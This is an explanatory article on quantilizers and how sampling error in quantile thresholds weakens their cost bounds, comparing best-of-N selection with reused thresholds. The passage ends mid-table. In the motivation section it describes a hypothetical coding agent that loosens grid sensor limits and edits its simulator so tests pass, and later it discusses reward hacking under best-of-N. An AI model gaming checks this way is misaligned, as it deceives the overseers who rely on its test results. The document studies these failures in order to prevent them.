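# How sampling error in quantile thresholds affects the guarantees of quantilizers

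## What does a quantilizer promise, and what must be known for the promise to hold?

A quantilizer is an agent that limits how hard it optimises. It ranks actions by a score and picks one at random from the top fraction q, whereas a maximiser takes the highest-scoring action. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed the design in *Quantilizers: A Safer Alternative to Maximizers for Limited Optimization*, a paper for a workshop at the AAAI-16 artificial intelligence conference (MIRI, *New paper*; AAAI, *AI, Ethics, and Society*).

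Quantilizers are attractive because there is a proven limit on their expected hidden harm. If the actions come from a distribution that people trust, such as imitated human behaviour, this harm is at most 1/q times that of the distribution, where q is the top fraction of actions the quantilizer chooses from. The proof covers an agent that knows exactly where the top fraction begins. A real system has to estimate that point from a finite sample of actions, and the estimate will be somewhat off.

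### Why maximising an imperfect score goes wrong

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, describe an agent that controls two switches at a railway junction. People assign a value of 0.9 to both trains running straight on, 0.7 and 0.4 to the two outcomes in which one train turns, and 0 to both turning, which makes them crash. The agent assigns the same values to the first three outcomes but 1.0 to the crash, so a maximiser with its values crashes the trains.

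Cross and colleagues also prove a general version. In a finite world where people rate no outcome as perfect, disagreement about a single outcome is enough for some score to drive human value to its minimum as the agent gets better at optimising. The proof shows that such a score exists, but doesn't estimate how often training would produce one. They still take the result as a reason to build agents that optimise less, and name quantilizers as an example.

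*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives a more realistic hypothetical example, in which a very capable coding agent maintains the software of an energy grid. Its score depends on the number of outages and whether the code passes simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the sensor limits that trigger them, then edits the simulator so that the tests still pass. Under the conditions the paper studies, random or simple behaviour is safe, and the danger comes from competence. This suggests keeping an agent close to some ordinary way of behaving, and Taylor's theorem quantifies how close is close enough.

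### The definition

Taylor calls the trusted distribution γ. It is also known as the *base distribution*, and γ(a) is the probability it gives to action a. The *utility* U(a) is the known, imperfect score of an action, and the *cost* c(a) is the harm that the utility leaves out. All that is known about c is that it is never negative.

The *threshold* t is the utility value at which the top fraction begins. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) defines it as the smallest number for which actions with utility above it have total probability at most q under γ. The quantilizer takes each action a with utility above t with probability γ(a)/q and never takes an action with utility below t. It assigns the remaining probability to the action whose utility equals t.

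Suppose q is 0.1, the best action has base probability 0.05, and the second best has 0.15. The quantilizer takes the best action with probability 0.05/0.1, or one half, and the second best with the remaining one half, which is less than the second action's γ(a)/q of 1.5. The remaining probability can never exceed γ(a)/q for the action at the threshold, because the actions at or above the threshold have a total base probability of at least q.

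The fraction q is measured by probability under γ, not by number of actions, so a thousand near-copies of one bad plan take up no more of the top fraction than the probability γ gives them. At q = 1 the agent imitates γ. As q shrinks towards zero, the agent approaches a maximiser restricted to actions γ might produce.

### The cost bound

The proof needs one more quantity. For an agent that takes action a with probability p(a), the *density ratio* is p(a)/γ(a), or how many times likelier the agent is to take the action than the base distribution is. The largest density ratio over all actions is the agent's *cost factor*, R. Then:

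expected cost = Σ p(a) c(a) = Σ [p(a)/γ(a)] γ(a) c(a) ≤ R × Σ γ(a) c(a) = R × (expected base cost)

The inequality replaces every density ratio with the largest one, which is valid because no cost is negative. A quantilizer's density ratio is never above 1/q, so its expected cost is at most 1/q times γ's expected cost. This bound is 10 times γ's expected cost for a 0.1-quantilizer and 100 times for a 0.01-quantilizer, as MIRI also states.

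The argument requires no assumptions about which actions are costly or how cost relates to utility, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses the cost function after seeing the agent's design.

The bound is also tight, because if all the cost falls on the action with the largest density ratio, the agent's expected cost is exactly R times the base cost. An agent that takes even one action with zero probability under γ therefore has no bound on its expected cost. Carey points out that under a smooth distribution over a continuous action space, every individual action has probability zero, so any rule that settles on one fixed action has unbounded hidden cost. This includes rules that maximise a weighted sum of utility and resemblance to human behaviour.

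Taylor's motivating example is an agent told to make money on the stock market, whose utility function doesn't account for causing a crash. Using invented numbers, suppose one in a million trades under γ would cause a crash that costs other people $10 million, and the rest are harmless. The expected cost under γ is then $10 per trade. Suppose also the worst case, in which the trade that causes the crash is the most profitable one available.

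| Agent | Chance of the crash trade | Expected hidden cost | Multiple of base cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitator (q = 1) | 1 in 1,000,000 | $10 | 1 |
| 0.1-quantilizer | 1 in 100,000 | $100 | 10 |
| 0.01-quantilizer | 1 in 10,000 | $1,000 | 100 |
| Maximiser | certain | $10,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

The factor of 100 is an upper limit, reached only when all the harm comes from the most profitable 1% of trades. If the crash trade were only moderately profitable, the 0.01-quantilizer would never make it, and the hidden harm would be zero. If harm were unrelated to profit, the quantilizer would on average do about as much harm as the human traders.

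### Why nothing else does better under the same cap

Many agents, including the imitator, keep their density ratios at or below 1/q. Taylor's second result is that the quantilizer has the highest expected utility of all such agents.

Suppose an agent must keep the probability of each action a at or below γ(a)/q. To maximize expected utility, it gives the best action as much probability as the limit allows, then the next best, and so on until the total reaches 1. The limits sum to 1/q over all actions, so the total reaches 1 when the agent has covered the top fraction q of actions, measured by γ. The result is a quantilizer. Any other distribution leaves some probability on a worse action while a better one is below its limit, and moving that probability to the better action would raise expected utility.

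Quantilizing is therefore the natural choice for someone who trusts a base distribution and knows only that the hidden cost is non-negative. Someone who knows more about the cost may do better with another design.

Developers of language models more often constrain a model by penalising it during reinforcement learning for drifting from its pretrained version, a common practice, as Marklund and colleagues note. The usual measure of drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of the density ratio over the agent's own actions. *Renyi divergence as a secondary objective*, a post on the Alignment Forum, relates this penalty to quantilization. KL divergence is one of the Rényi divergences, a family whose member at one extreme is the logarithm of the *largest* density ratio. An agent that trades score against that extreme member is a quantilizer. With any other member,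 the agent may make some actions much more likely than the base distribution does.

An agent can have a small KL divergence from γ and still have a large cost factor. For example, an agent might copy γ but raise the probability of one action from one in a million to 1%, and scale down the other probabilities proportionally. Its KL divergence from γ is about 0.08, compared with about 4.6 for a 0.01-quantilizer, but its cost factor is 10,000.

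### When hidden effects can be good as well as bad

Carey drops the restriction that cost be non-negative by splitting true performance into the utility and a *hidden reward*, which may be positive or negative. Carey assumes that the hidden reward averages at least −L under γ, for some loss L. The performance an agent can guarantee then depends on the limits of the hidden reward.

Suppose first that the hidden reward has a ceiling, B. The shortfall below the ceiling, B minus the hidden reward, is never negative, so we can treat it as a cost. Its average under γ is at most B + L, so its average under the quantilizer is at most (B + L)/q. Rearranging gives Carey's version of the guarantee, that the quantilizer's expected hidden reward is at least −L/q − B(1 − q)/q. With B = 0, this is Taylor's bound. A positive ceiling weakens the bound, because hidden benefits in the base distribution can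 mask hidden harms. In the trading example with L = $10, raising the ceiling from zero to $10 raises the worst expected loss of the 0.01-quantilizer from $1,000 to $1,990.

With a floor on the hidden reward but no ceiling, quantilizing loses its advantage. A maximiser can then lose at most the floor, an imitator at most L, and the best guarantee belongs to one or the other. (Carey's theorem as printed puts every strategy's guarantee below both figures. The proof ends with a weighted average of the two, which shows only that no strategy beats the better one, but the practical conclusion needs no more than that.)

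If there is neither a floor nor a ceiling, every agent except the pure imitator can lose without limit. Suppose the crash trade still does $10 million of harm and has a one-in-a-million probability under γ, while a dull trade outside the top 1%, which humans make 1% of the time, does $1,000 of unseen good. Under γ, the two effects cancel in expectation. The 0.01-quantilizer makes the crash trade 100 times as often and never makes the dull one, so it loses $1,000 in expectation. If both effects were a thousand times larger, the average under γ would still be zero, but the quantilizer's expected loss would be $1 million. MIRI mentions the same weakness, that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to be very good or very bad, along with a separate problem over repeated decisions.

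How much this undermines quantilizers depends on the task. Assuming that hidden effects are mostly harmful seems reasonable for a narrow job where people have written down nearly everything good that the work can achieve. The assumption is much less reasonable for an agent with broad influence, whose ordinary actions have large and complex consequences. Estimating the threshold carefully doesn't solve the problem there, because a quantilizer with the exact threshold also fails.

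### What the proof takes as known

If cost is non-negative, an operator needs to know the threshold and the expected base cost to get a figure for expected harm from the theorem.

Suppose an agent estimates the threshold t and draws from γ until it gets an action at or above the estimate. Let P be the true probability of such an action under γ, called the *tail mass* of the estimated threshold. Every acceptable action is then 1/P times likelier than under γ, so the cost factor is 1/P, whatever q the designer intended. If the designer wanted the top 1% but set the threshold so high that only 0.5% of γ lies above it, the cost factor is 200 instead of 100, which weakens the cost bound. If the threshold is too low, with a tail mass of 2%, the factor is 50, and the agent is safer than intended but earns less utility.

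The theorem bounds a quantilizer's expected cost only as a multiple of the expected base cost, so the operator must also know the base cost. With a multiple of 100, an operator who believes the base cost is $10 when it is $50 will expect a ceiling of $1,000, but the true ceiling is $5,000. Rare harms make the base cost hard to check. A record of 1,000 human trades has about a 0.1% chance of containing the one-in-a-million crash, so nearly every such record would suggest a base cost of zero. The same error in the base cost would mislead the operator of a plain imitator just as much. Only quantilizers also have threshold error, and the two errors multiply. If the tail mass is 0.5% instead of the intended 1%, and the base cost is $50, the ceiling is $10,000.

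Carey acknowledges that the quantilizers in the paper's experiments learned from sampled behaviour without access to the base distribution, and that this may compromise the guarantee.

Someone who has only a sample of N actions from γ can estimate the threshold by ranking them by utility and taking the k-th largest value, with k/N close to q. Statisticians call this value an *order statistic*. If there are no ties, one further action drawn from γ is equally likely to land at any of the N + 1 possible ranks, so its chance of beating the k-th largest value is k/(N + 1), whatever the shape of γ. With 999 actions and k = 10, that chance is exactly 1%.

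But 1% is an average over all the samples the designer might have drawn. If, for example, half of all samples give a threshold with a tail mass of 0.5% and the other half give one with 1.5%, the average tail mass is 1%, as intended. The cost factors are 200 and about 67. Their average is about 133, higher than the factor of 100 for a tail mass of exactly 1%, because cutting the tail mass by 0.5 percentage points raises the cost factor by more than an equal increase lowers it.

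The designer could now make two kinds of promise. An *average guarantee* bounds the expected cost averaged over random calibration samples, for example at 133 times the base cost. A *realised guarantee* holds, with a stated probability, for the one threshold actually in use. Here a designer who wanted to be 95% sure could promise only a factor of 200, since half of all samples lead to it. The average may be the right figure for someone running many independently calibrated systems, but it is of little use to someone who runs one system and drew the bad sample.

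Which promise matters more depends on how the system uses its sample. In *batch selection*, the agent draws N fresh actions for each decision and chooses at random among the k with the highest utility. With a *reused threshold*, the designer estimates the threshold once from a calibration sample, and the agent applies it to many decisions, each time drawing from γ until an action clears it. Commenters on *Explained simply quantilizers*, a LessWrong post, suggest both as practical ways to build a quantilizer today. One of them recalls that batch selection has good guarantees, but does not recall how good they are.

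## Does picking from the top of one finite batch weaken the cost bound?

Picking from the top of a finite batch preserves the full cost bound. An agent that picks among the top k of N draws has a cost factor of at most N/k. When k/N equals q, this is the same 1/q bound that Taylor proved for an agent with the exact threshold, and it holds for any batch size. The finite sample reduces the agent's utility instead.

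### An agent can only take what it drew

Suppose an agent draws m actions independently from γ and takes one of them, by any rule at all. The rule can be random, badly designed or malicious. The agent takes action a only if a is among the m draws, and each draw has probability γ(a) of being a. So:

P(agent takes a) ≤ P(draw 1 is a) + P(draw 2 is a) + … + P(draw m is a) = m × γ(a)

Every density ratio is therefore at most m, and so is the cost factor. Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, prove this as a lemma for arbitrary sets of actions rather than single actions, so their result also covers continuous action spaces.

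In the trading example, about one in 10,000 batches of 100 trades contains the one-in-a-million crash trade. Even a rule that took a crash trade whenever the batch contained one would have an expected hidden cost of just under $1,000, or 100 times the base cost.

### The density ratio of batch selection

For the top 10 of 1,000 draws, the general bound gives a cost factor of 1,000. The true factor is 100, because the agent chooses at random among ten actions.

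To see this, follow the first draw. The agent takes action a by way of this draw only if three things happen. The draw has to be a, which has probability γ(a). It has to rank in the top k, which means that at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws score higher. And the agent has to pick it from the k candidates, which has probability 1/k. The same reasoning applies to each of the N draws, so multiplying by N and dividing by γ(a) gives:

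density ratio of a = (N/k) × P(at most k − 1 of the other N − 1 draws score higher than a)

(The agent breaks ties in utility at random, and a draw that wins the tie-break counts as higher.) The last factor is a probability, so the density ratio never exceeds N/k. If qN is not a whole number, the designer should round k up. With q = 0.01 and 150 draws, the cap is 75 for k = 2 but 150 for k = 1.

Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, use this procedure to choose among a language model's responses. They start from an optimisation problem that rewards a high score and penalises any density ratio above a limit M. The solution is the base distribution restricted to its top 1/M, which is a quantilizer with q = 1/M. To approximate it, they draw N responses and pick uniformly from the top N/M, rounded up. They note that the density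 ratio never exceeds M, however large N is.

With k = 1, batch selection becomes *best-of-N*. The system draws N responses, scores each with a learned reward model, and returns the highest-scoring one. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) describes this as one of the most widely used ways to improve a model's answers without further training. The density ratio of best-of-N is at most N. A designer who accepts a cost factor of 100 can therefore use the best of 100, the top 10 of 1,000 or the top 100 of 10,000.

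These options have the same cap but distribute probability differently. The table applies the formula to actions at different ranks, assuming a smooth base distribution in which no single action has much probability.

| Share of γ that scores higher than the action | Exact 0.01-quantilizer | Best of 100 | Top 10 of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.5% | 100 | 61 | 97 |
| 1.5% | 0 | 22 | 7 |
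| 2% | 0 | 14 | 0.5 |

The theorem concerns the worst case over all cost functions, where the two agents are equal, but either can do more harm in a particular case. If 2% of trades were more profitable than the crash trade, the exact quantilizer would never make the crash trade, while best-of-100 would make it 14 times as often as humans do, at an expected cost of roughly $140. If only 0.5% of trades were more profitable, best-of-100 would be the safer of the two.

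The tenth-best of 1,000 draws only estimates where the top 1% begins, and the estimate will sometimes be too high. This error doesn't affect the cost bound, because the agent chooses from the 1,000 actions it already has rather than drawing more actions from γ above that mark.

### What the agent loses

Measuring the loss by rank requires no assumptions about the shape of γ. The tail mass of the chosen action is the share of γ that scores at least as high, so lower is better. If there are no ties, the j-th highest of N draws has an average tail mass of j/(N + 1). Averaging over j from 1 to k gives (k + 1)/(2(N + 1)) for batch selection. An exact quantilizer spreads its choices evenly over the top k/N of γ, so its average is k/(2N).

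The agent can also miss the true top fraction. All 100 draws fall outside the top 1% with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, in which case best-of-100 cannot choose from it. With larger k, the k candidates may include some from inside the top fraction and some from outside it.

| Procedure, all with a cost factor of at most 100 | Average tail mass of the chosen action | Chance of missing the true top 1% |
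|---|---|---|
| Best of 100 | 0.99% | 37% |
| Top 10 of 1,000 | 0.55% | 12% |
| Top 100 of 10,000 | 0.505% | 4% |
| Exact threshold | 0.5% | 0% |

How much these misses matter depends on the utility function. One common measure for language models is the *win rate*, the chance that the chosen response scores higher than a fresh response from the base model, with ties counting half. Without ties, this is 1 minus the average tail mass. The win rate is 99.0% for best-of-100 and 99.5% for the exact quantilizer, so by this measure the misses hardly matter. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that the win rate of best-of-n is at most n/(n + 1), which is also 99.0% for n = 100.

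Sriraman and Block show that batch selection has a win rate of at least 1 − 1/(2M) − 1/N, compared with 1 − 1/(2M) for the exact top fraction. When N/M is a whole number, the averages above give a gap of less than 1/(2N) between the two win rates.

But if only actions in the true top 1% solve the problem, best-of-100 succeeds 63% of the time, while the exact quantilizer always succeeds. With larger batches, the chance of a miss falls roughly as 0.4/√k, so halving it takes four times as many draws.

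### Noise in the scores

The proof doesn't require the utility to be accurate. No matter how the scorer ranks a batch, only k draws are eligible, and the agent picks each with probability 1/k. The bound therefore holds even if the scorer is noisy, biased, or designed by an adversary to rank the most harmful actions first.

Purely random scores are the safest case. Every draw is then equally likely to win, so the agent imitates γ, with a cost factor of 1 and no gain in utility. A scorer that overlooks crashes is more dangerous because it can raise the cost factor to the cap, but the cap is designed for this case.

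The performance lost to bad scoring can be large. Sriraman and Block bound this loss by treating the scorer's mistakes as a hidden cost. Let ε be the chance that the scorer is wrong about which of two base responses is better (a mistake about a tie counts half). After selection with density ratio at most M, these mistakes shift the win rate by at most M × ε. If the scorer gets one pair in 1,000 wrong and M is 100, the true win rate could be 10 percentage points below the win rate calculated from its scores.

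For best-of-N, the multiplier is N, so drawing more responses can make the result worse, a form of reward hacking. With a fixed top fraction, the multiplier stays at M as the batch grows.

Huang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for expected quality. They find that best-of-N can lose an amount proportional to √N times the scorer's root-mean-square error on base responses. With 100 draws and an error of 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, the loss is about 0.2, ignoring constant factors. They also construct cases in which best-of-N loses that much, up to logarithmic factors, so a better proof could not remove the √N.

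### Ways to lose the bound

The proof requires the designer to fix N before seeing any scores. If the agent instead keeps drawing until it finds an action it accepts, the cost factor can be far larger than the number of draws in a given run. Suppose it stops at the first action whose score clears a threshold that only 0.1% of draws clear. About 1% of the time it stops within ten draws, and someone reading the log of such a run would infer a cost factor of at most 10. The actual factor is 1,000, in short runs as well as long ones, because the accepted action always comes from the top 0.1%.

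A version of the bound holds if one uses the *average* number of draws. The agent decides whether to make the j-th draw based only on the earlier draws, so the probability that it makes this draw and gets a is P(it makes the j-th draw) × γ(a). Summing over j gives γ(a) times the expected number of draws, which is 1,000 in the example. Flamich and Wells (2024), in *Some Notes on the Sample Complexity of Approximate Channel Simulation*, cite the same limit as a lower bound on the number of draws: a procedure that examines draws one by one and reproduces a target distribution exactly must, on average, examine at least as many draws as the target's largest density ratio.

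Retries also raise the cap, from 100 to 500 if an operator runs the top-10-of-1,000 procedure five times and keeps the highest-scoring result.

Dependence between draws breaks the cap only if it changes the distribution of the individual draws. The inequality adds up the probability that each draw is a, and this sum is the same whether or not the draws are independent. If a batch consists of 100 copies of one draw, the agent imitates γ. The cap still holds, but the formula for the density ratio and the performance figures no longer apply.

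The problem is serious when a search uses the scores of earlier plans to produce later ones. For example, an agent might write a plan, check its score, and then revise the best plan so far. The later plans are no longer draws from γ, and γ might almost never produce them. A cost bound calculated as if they were draws from γ is not guaranteed to hold.

The cost must also depend only on the action. Taylor's bound holds even if an adversary chooses the cost function after studying the agent's design, but not if the adversary chooses it after seeing the batch. An adversary who could see which action the agent picked could assign $10 million of harm to that action and none to any other. A fresh draw from γ would almost never be the same action, so the base cost would be close to zero, while the agent would cause the full $10 million of harm every time.

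A more ordinary version arises when the agent has to carry out an action to score it. If it can learn a trade's profit only by making the trade, scoring a batch of 1,000 means making 1,000 real trades. The expected harm is then 1,000 times the base cost, ten times the supposed cap.

### Why a small average divergence is not a cost bound

Researchers usually measure how much best-of-N differs from the base model by KL divergence, which many papers give as log N − (N − 1)/N. Beirami and colleagues show that this formula is only an upper bound. It is nearly exact when every response is so unlikely that a batch rarely contains the same one twice. If a model has just two equally likely responses, the divergence cannot exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as N increases. The cap of N on how many times more likely a response can become is also loose in this example,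 because a probability of one half can at most double.

Best-of-100 and an exact 0.01-quantilizer both have a cost factor of 100, even though best-of-100 appears to stay closer to the base distribution. The formula gives about 3.6 for best-of-100, against 4.6 for the quantilizer.

The choice of measure can reverse which procedure looks better. Beirami and colleagues find that best-of-n offers a better trade between win rate and KL divergence than *rewind-and-repeat*, which draws until a response reaches a known threshold and is therefore an exact quantilizer. At a divergence of 3.6, the quantilizer accepts the top 2.7% and has a win rate of 98.7%, compared with 99.0% for best-of-100. But the quantilizer's cost factor is only 37, compared with 100 for best-of-100. If both have a cost factor of 100, the quantilizer has the higher win rate, 99.5% to 99.0%, as Taylor's optimality result implies.

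An agent with a small divergence can still have a huge cost factor, because the logarithm shrinks large density ratios before they enter the average. For example, an agent that makes the crash trade about 31% of the time and otherwise copies γ has a divergence of 3.6, the same as best-of-100. Its expected hidden cost is about $3 million per trade, compared with at most $1,000 for best-of-100. Best-of-100 is protected because it can choose only from 100 draws from γ, a limit that another agent with the same divergence may not have.

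*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a related result for models trained with a KL penalty. If the errors in the score are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous errors are not especially rare, some models reach arbitrarily high scores while being no more useful than the base model. With light-tailed errors the penalty can work well, and the reward models measured in the paper were consistent with light tails. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) adds that a small change is enough to concentrate probability on an exploit the base model already comes close to, so distance from the base model alone can't rank methods by vulnerability. KL divergence is still a reasonable measure of how much of the base model's general behaviour survives.

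### How many draws an almost exact quantilizer needs

A designer who knows the threshold can approximate the exact quantilizer very closely with a modest number of draws by using *rejection sampling*, which dates back to John von Neumann. If the target distribution's density ratios never exceed M, the sampler accepts each draw with probability equal to its density ratio divided by M. For a quantilizer, this means accepting actions above the threshold and rejecting those below it, though an action exactly at the threshold may need to be accepted or rejected at random.

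Each draw is accepted with probability 1/M, so all n draws fail with probability (1 − 1/M)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−n/M). Block and Polyanskiy use this to show that M log(1/ε) draws are enough to succeed with probability at least 1 − ε. With M = 1/q, that is (1/q) log(1/ε) draws. If every draw fails, the sampler returns one of the rejected draws at random.

For q = 0.01, a 1% failure rate takes 461 draws, and a failure rate of one in a million takes 1,382. The cost factor stays at 100 throughout because a rejected action is, if anything, less likely than under γ.

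No selection rule can do much better. With 50 draws, the bound that holds for any rule limits the chance of taking something from the top 1% to 50 × 1%, or one half. The same inequality caps both the harm from rare bad actions and the agent's access to rare good ones. Block and Polyanskiy extend both the method and the lower limit to targets whose density ratios have no upper bound, and Flamich and Wells later improved the constants.

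These figures assume the threshold is known. Batch selection in effect estimates it again for every decision, which takes far more draws. To reduce the chance of missing the true top 1% to 1% while keeping the cost factor at 100, it needs about 158,000 draws per decision instead of 461. A designer can avoid most of those draws by estimating the threshold once and reusing it, but the agent then takes actions from γ that were not in the calibration sample, so the proof for batch selection no longer applies.

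## What goes wrong when a threshold is estimated once and then reused?

A threshold that is too high gives the agent a larger cost factor than the designer intended, and that factor applies to every decision the agent makes with the threshold. With 1,000 calibration actions and a target of the top 1%, the cost factor averages 111 instead of 100, and it exceeds 184 for one in twenty sets of calibration actions.

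The threshold is the k-th largest of N calibration utilities. A threshold with tail mass P has a cost factor of 1/P, so the guarantee depends on how P varies from one calibration sample to the next.

### How the tail mass varies

Give each action a number V, the share of γ that scores at least as high. If there are no ties, 1% of draws from γ have a V below 0.01, 2% have a V below 0.02, and so on, so V is uniform between 0 and 1. The action with the k-th largest utility has the k-th smallest V, and that V is the tail mass P. So P is at most x exactly when at least k of the N calibration actions land in the top x of γ:

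chance that P ≤ x = Σ C(N, j) × x^j × (1 − x)^(N−j), summed over j from k to N

Here C(N, j) is the number of ways to choose j actions out of N. Differentiating gives the density of P:

density at x = N!/[(k − 1)! (N − k)!] × x^(k−1) × (1 − x)^(N−k)

This is the Beta(k, N − k + 1) distribution, with mean k/(N + 1). It depends only on N and k, not on γ or the utility function.

Umsonst, Ruths and Sandberg (2021), in *Finite sample guarantees for quantile estimation*, use the same law to set alarm thresholds for control systems. They point out that a small error in the threshold can cause a large error in the alarm rate, depending on the shape of the distribution. For the same reason, a designer who knows a trading agent's threshold to within a dollar of profit may still badly misestimate its cost factor.

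To find the average cost factor, multiply the density by 1/x and integrate. This lowers the power of x by one, and the factorials then simplify to:

average of 1/P = N/(k − 1) if k is at least 2, and infinite if k = 1

The table applies these formulas to a target of q = 0.01.

| Calibration actions (N) | k | Median cost factor | Average cost factor | Factor exceeded 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
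| 100 | 1 | 145 | Infinite | 1,950 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 103 | 111 | 184 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 100 | 101 | 119 |

The top right figure is easy to check by hand. With k = 1, the tail mass exceeds x only if all 100 calibration actions fall outside the top x, which has probability (1 − x)¹⁰⁰. This probability equals 0.95 when x is about 0.000513, which makes the figure 1/0.000513, or about 1,950.

A larger sample makes the misses smaller but does not make them rare. The cost factor exceeds 100 for 63% of samples in the first row, 54% in the second and 51% in the third. Zwart (2026), in *Conformal Tradeoffs*, found the same pattern in simulations of *conformal prediction*, a method that uses a calibrated threshold to produce sets of answers that contain the truth with a chosen frequency. When the target was 90% and no correction was applied, the sets missed it in about 40% of runs with 50 calibration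 cases and about 42% with 500. Each run measured the success rate over 100 new cases, and the results closely matched the theory.

### Why errors in P do not balance out in 1/P

With 1,000 calibration actions and k = 10, P has a mean of about 1% and a standard deviation of 0.31 percentage points. The cost factor is 146 for a threshold one standard deviation too strict and 76 for one that is one standard deviation too loose, so the two average 111, which is above the target of 100. For small q, the average factor is roughly 1 + 1/k times the target.

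Conformal prediction doesn't have this problem on average. In *Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws*, Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas (2026) describe the success rate of a calibrated threshold as a single draw from a Beta distribution. The usual guarantee fixes only the mean of that distribution. In their example, with 30 calibration cases and a target of 90%, the success rate falls below 85% about 15% of the time. The average still meets the target, and the success rate is the quantity users care about. A quantilizer's designer cares about 1/P, which has the wrong average even when the average of P is correct.

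The infinite average at k = 1 comes from thresholds whose tail mass P is near zero. *Tail representations for absolute, signed-power, inverse, and logarithmic moments* (2026) proves that the behaviour of a positive quantity near zero determines whether the average of its inverse is finite. When k = 1, halving a very small x roughly halves the chance that P falls below x but doubles the cost factor. Each halving therefore adds about the same amount to the average, and because x can be halved indefinitely, the total is infinite. When k = 2, each halving divides the chance by about four, so the total is finite.

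The agent's waiting time also shows this, because the agent needs 1/P draws on average to find an acceptable action. With k = 1, it has to match or beat the best of N calibration actions. The best of N + m draws is equally likely to be any of them, so the chance that m new draws all fail is N/(N + m). With N = 100, there is a 5% chance that 1,900 new draws all fail. Adding up these chances over every m gives the average wait, and the sum is infinite. Cut the Knot's *Waiting for a Larger Number* gives this proof for a single earlier draw, and Holmes and Strawderman (1969), in *A note on the waiting times between record observations*, already called the infinite expectation well known.

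In the trading example the average is large but finite, because the probability of making the crash trade can't exceed 1. Suppose the crash trade is the most profitable one, with a base probability of one in a million, and the designer sets the threshold at the highest profit among 100 calibration trades. Averaged over calibration samples, the expected hidden cost is then about $9,600 per trade, or 960 times the base cost. Roughly $1,000 of this comes from the one sample in 10,000 that contains the crash trade. In that case the threshold equals the crash trade's profit, so the agent crashes the market every time. Best-of-100 also scores 100 trades, but its expected cost is at most $1,000.

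### Ties and near-copies

Ties in utility are harmless if the agent accepts actions whose utility equals the threshold. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) shows that the Beta law gives a lower bound on the success rate when there are ties. By the same argument, ties can only increase a quantilizer's tail mass, so the cost factors in the table become upper bounds. Ties are dangerous if the agent accepts only actions that score strictly above the threshold. For example, if the score is pass or fail and the threshold is a pass, no action can exceed it and the agent keeps drawing forever.

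Near-copies in the calibration sample are more serious. Ramos and colleagues find that when scores come in clusters, such as many readings from one patient or video, the sample behaves as if it contained one reading per cluster. If a designer collects 1,000 trades that are really 100 independent trades recorded ten times each, the tenth-largest profit is the last copy of the best trade. The first row of the table then applies, where the average is infinite, although the designer believes the second row does.

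### One error, many decisions

If the designer drew a new calibration sample for every decision, the average cost factor over many decisions would approach 111 for N = 1,000 and k = 10. With a reused threshold, every decision has the same cost factor, 1/P, so the average stays at 1/P.

The number of acceptable actions the agent finds shows the same effect. Among 100,000 later draws from γ, about 1,000 should clear a threshold set at the top 1%. If the tail mass were exactly 1%, this count would have a standard deviation of about 31. With the estimated threshold, it is about 316, because all the draws share the same error. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) derives the beta-binomial distribution of such counts.

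The designer can't find the error by checking the threshold against the calibration sample. If no scores are tied, exactly k of the N sampled actions score at or above the k-th largest score, whether the true tail mass is 0.5% or 2%. Zwart therefore keeps a separate audit sample to measure how a calibrated rule behaves.

The effect of a shared error depends on whether harm comes from decisions separately or in combination. If the total harm is the sum of separate harms from each decision, a tail mass 10% below target raises the bound on the total by about 11%, however many decisions there are. But some harm comes from combinations of actions, as when twenty sales in a row start a panic that one sale would not. The bound then depends on the density ratio of the whole sequence, which is the product of the ratios for the separate decisions.

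Taylor illustrates this with two simple games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and receives that much utility, and the base distribution is uniform. If q = 1/8, an agent that quantilizes each game separately always picks two numbers above 0.875. The base distribution does so with probability 1/64, so if all the harm comes from such pairs, the agent's expected harm is 64 times that of the base distribution. An agent that quantilizes the games together chooses from the top eighth of pairs, ranked by sum. It picks two numbers above 0.875 with probability 1/8, so its expected harm is 8 times that of the base distribution. This is the weakness in repeated games that MIRI mentions, and it arises even when the agent knows the threshold exactly.

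Taylor also describes a trading agent that buys or sells one share each minute, while another computer records the choices as bits and eventually runs them as a program. If the base distribution gives buying and selling equal probability, no single choice can become more than twice as likely. Yet a long enough sequence of choices could form a dangerous program that the base distribution would almost never produce.

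Threshold error compounds in the same way. Suppose a designer wants a cost factor of at most 100 over a sequence of 20 decisions. Each decision can then have a factor of at most 100^(1/20), or about 1.26, which means choosing from the top 79%. If the tail mass is 10% below target, each decision's factor is multiplied by 1/0.9. Over 20 decisions, this multiplies the total factor by (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8.2, raising it from 100 to about 820. With 100 calibration actions and k = 80, about one calibration sample in thirty produces an error at least this large.

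Averaged over calibration samples, the cost factor for the sequence of 20 decisions is about 202 when one threshold is reused, compared with about 112 when each decision gets a fresh calibration sample with the same N and k. The individual thresholds are equally accurate in both cases, but a bad threshold raises all 20 factors when it is reused.

The average cost factor for a sequence of decisions can be infinite even when the average for a single decision is finite. For T decisions, the factor is 1/P^T, and its average is finite only if k is greater than T. With k = 10, the average factor is 111 for one decision but infinite for any sequence of ten or more. As before, a finite set of actions would cap the average, but the cap could be very high.

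### One threshold for different situations

A threshold can have the right tail mass overall and still be far too strict in some situations. Suppose a trading agent works equally often in a busy market and a quiet one. The designer mixes calibration trades from both and finds a threshold with a tail mass of exactly 1%. But 1.99% of trades clear it in the busy market and only 0.01% in the quiet one.

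| Market | Tail mass | Cost factor |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | 0.0199 | 50 |
| Quiet | 0.0001 | 10,000 |
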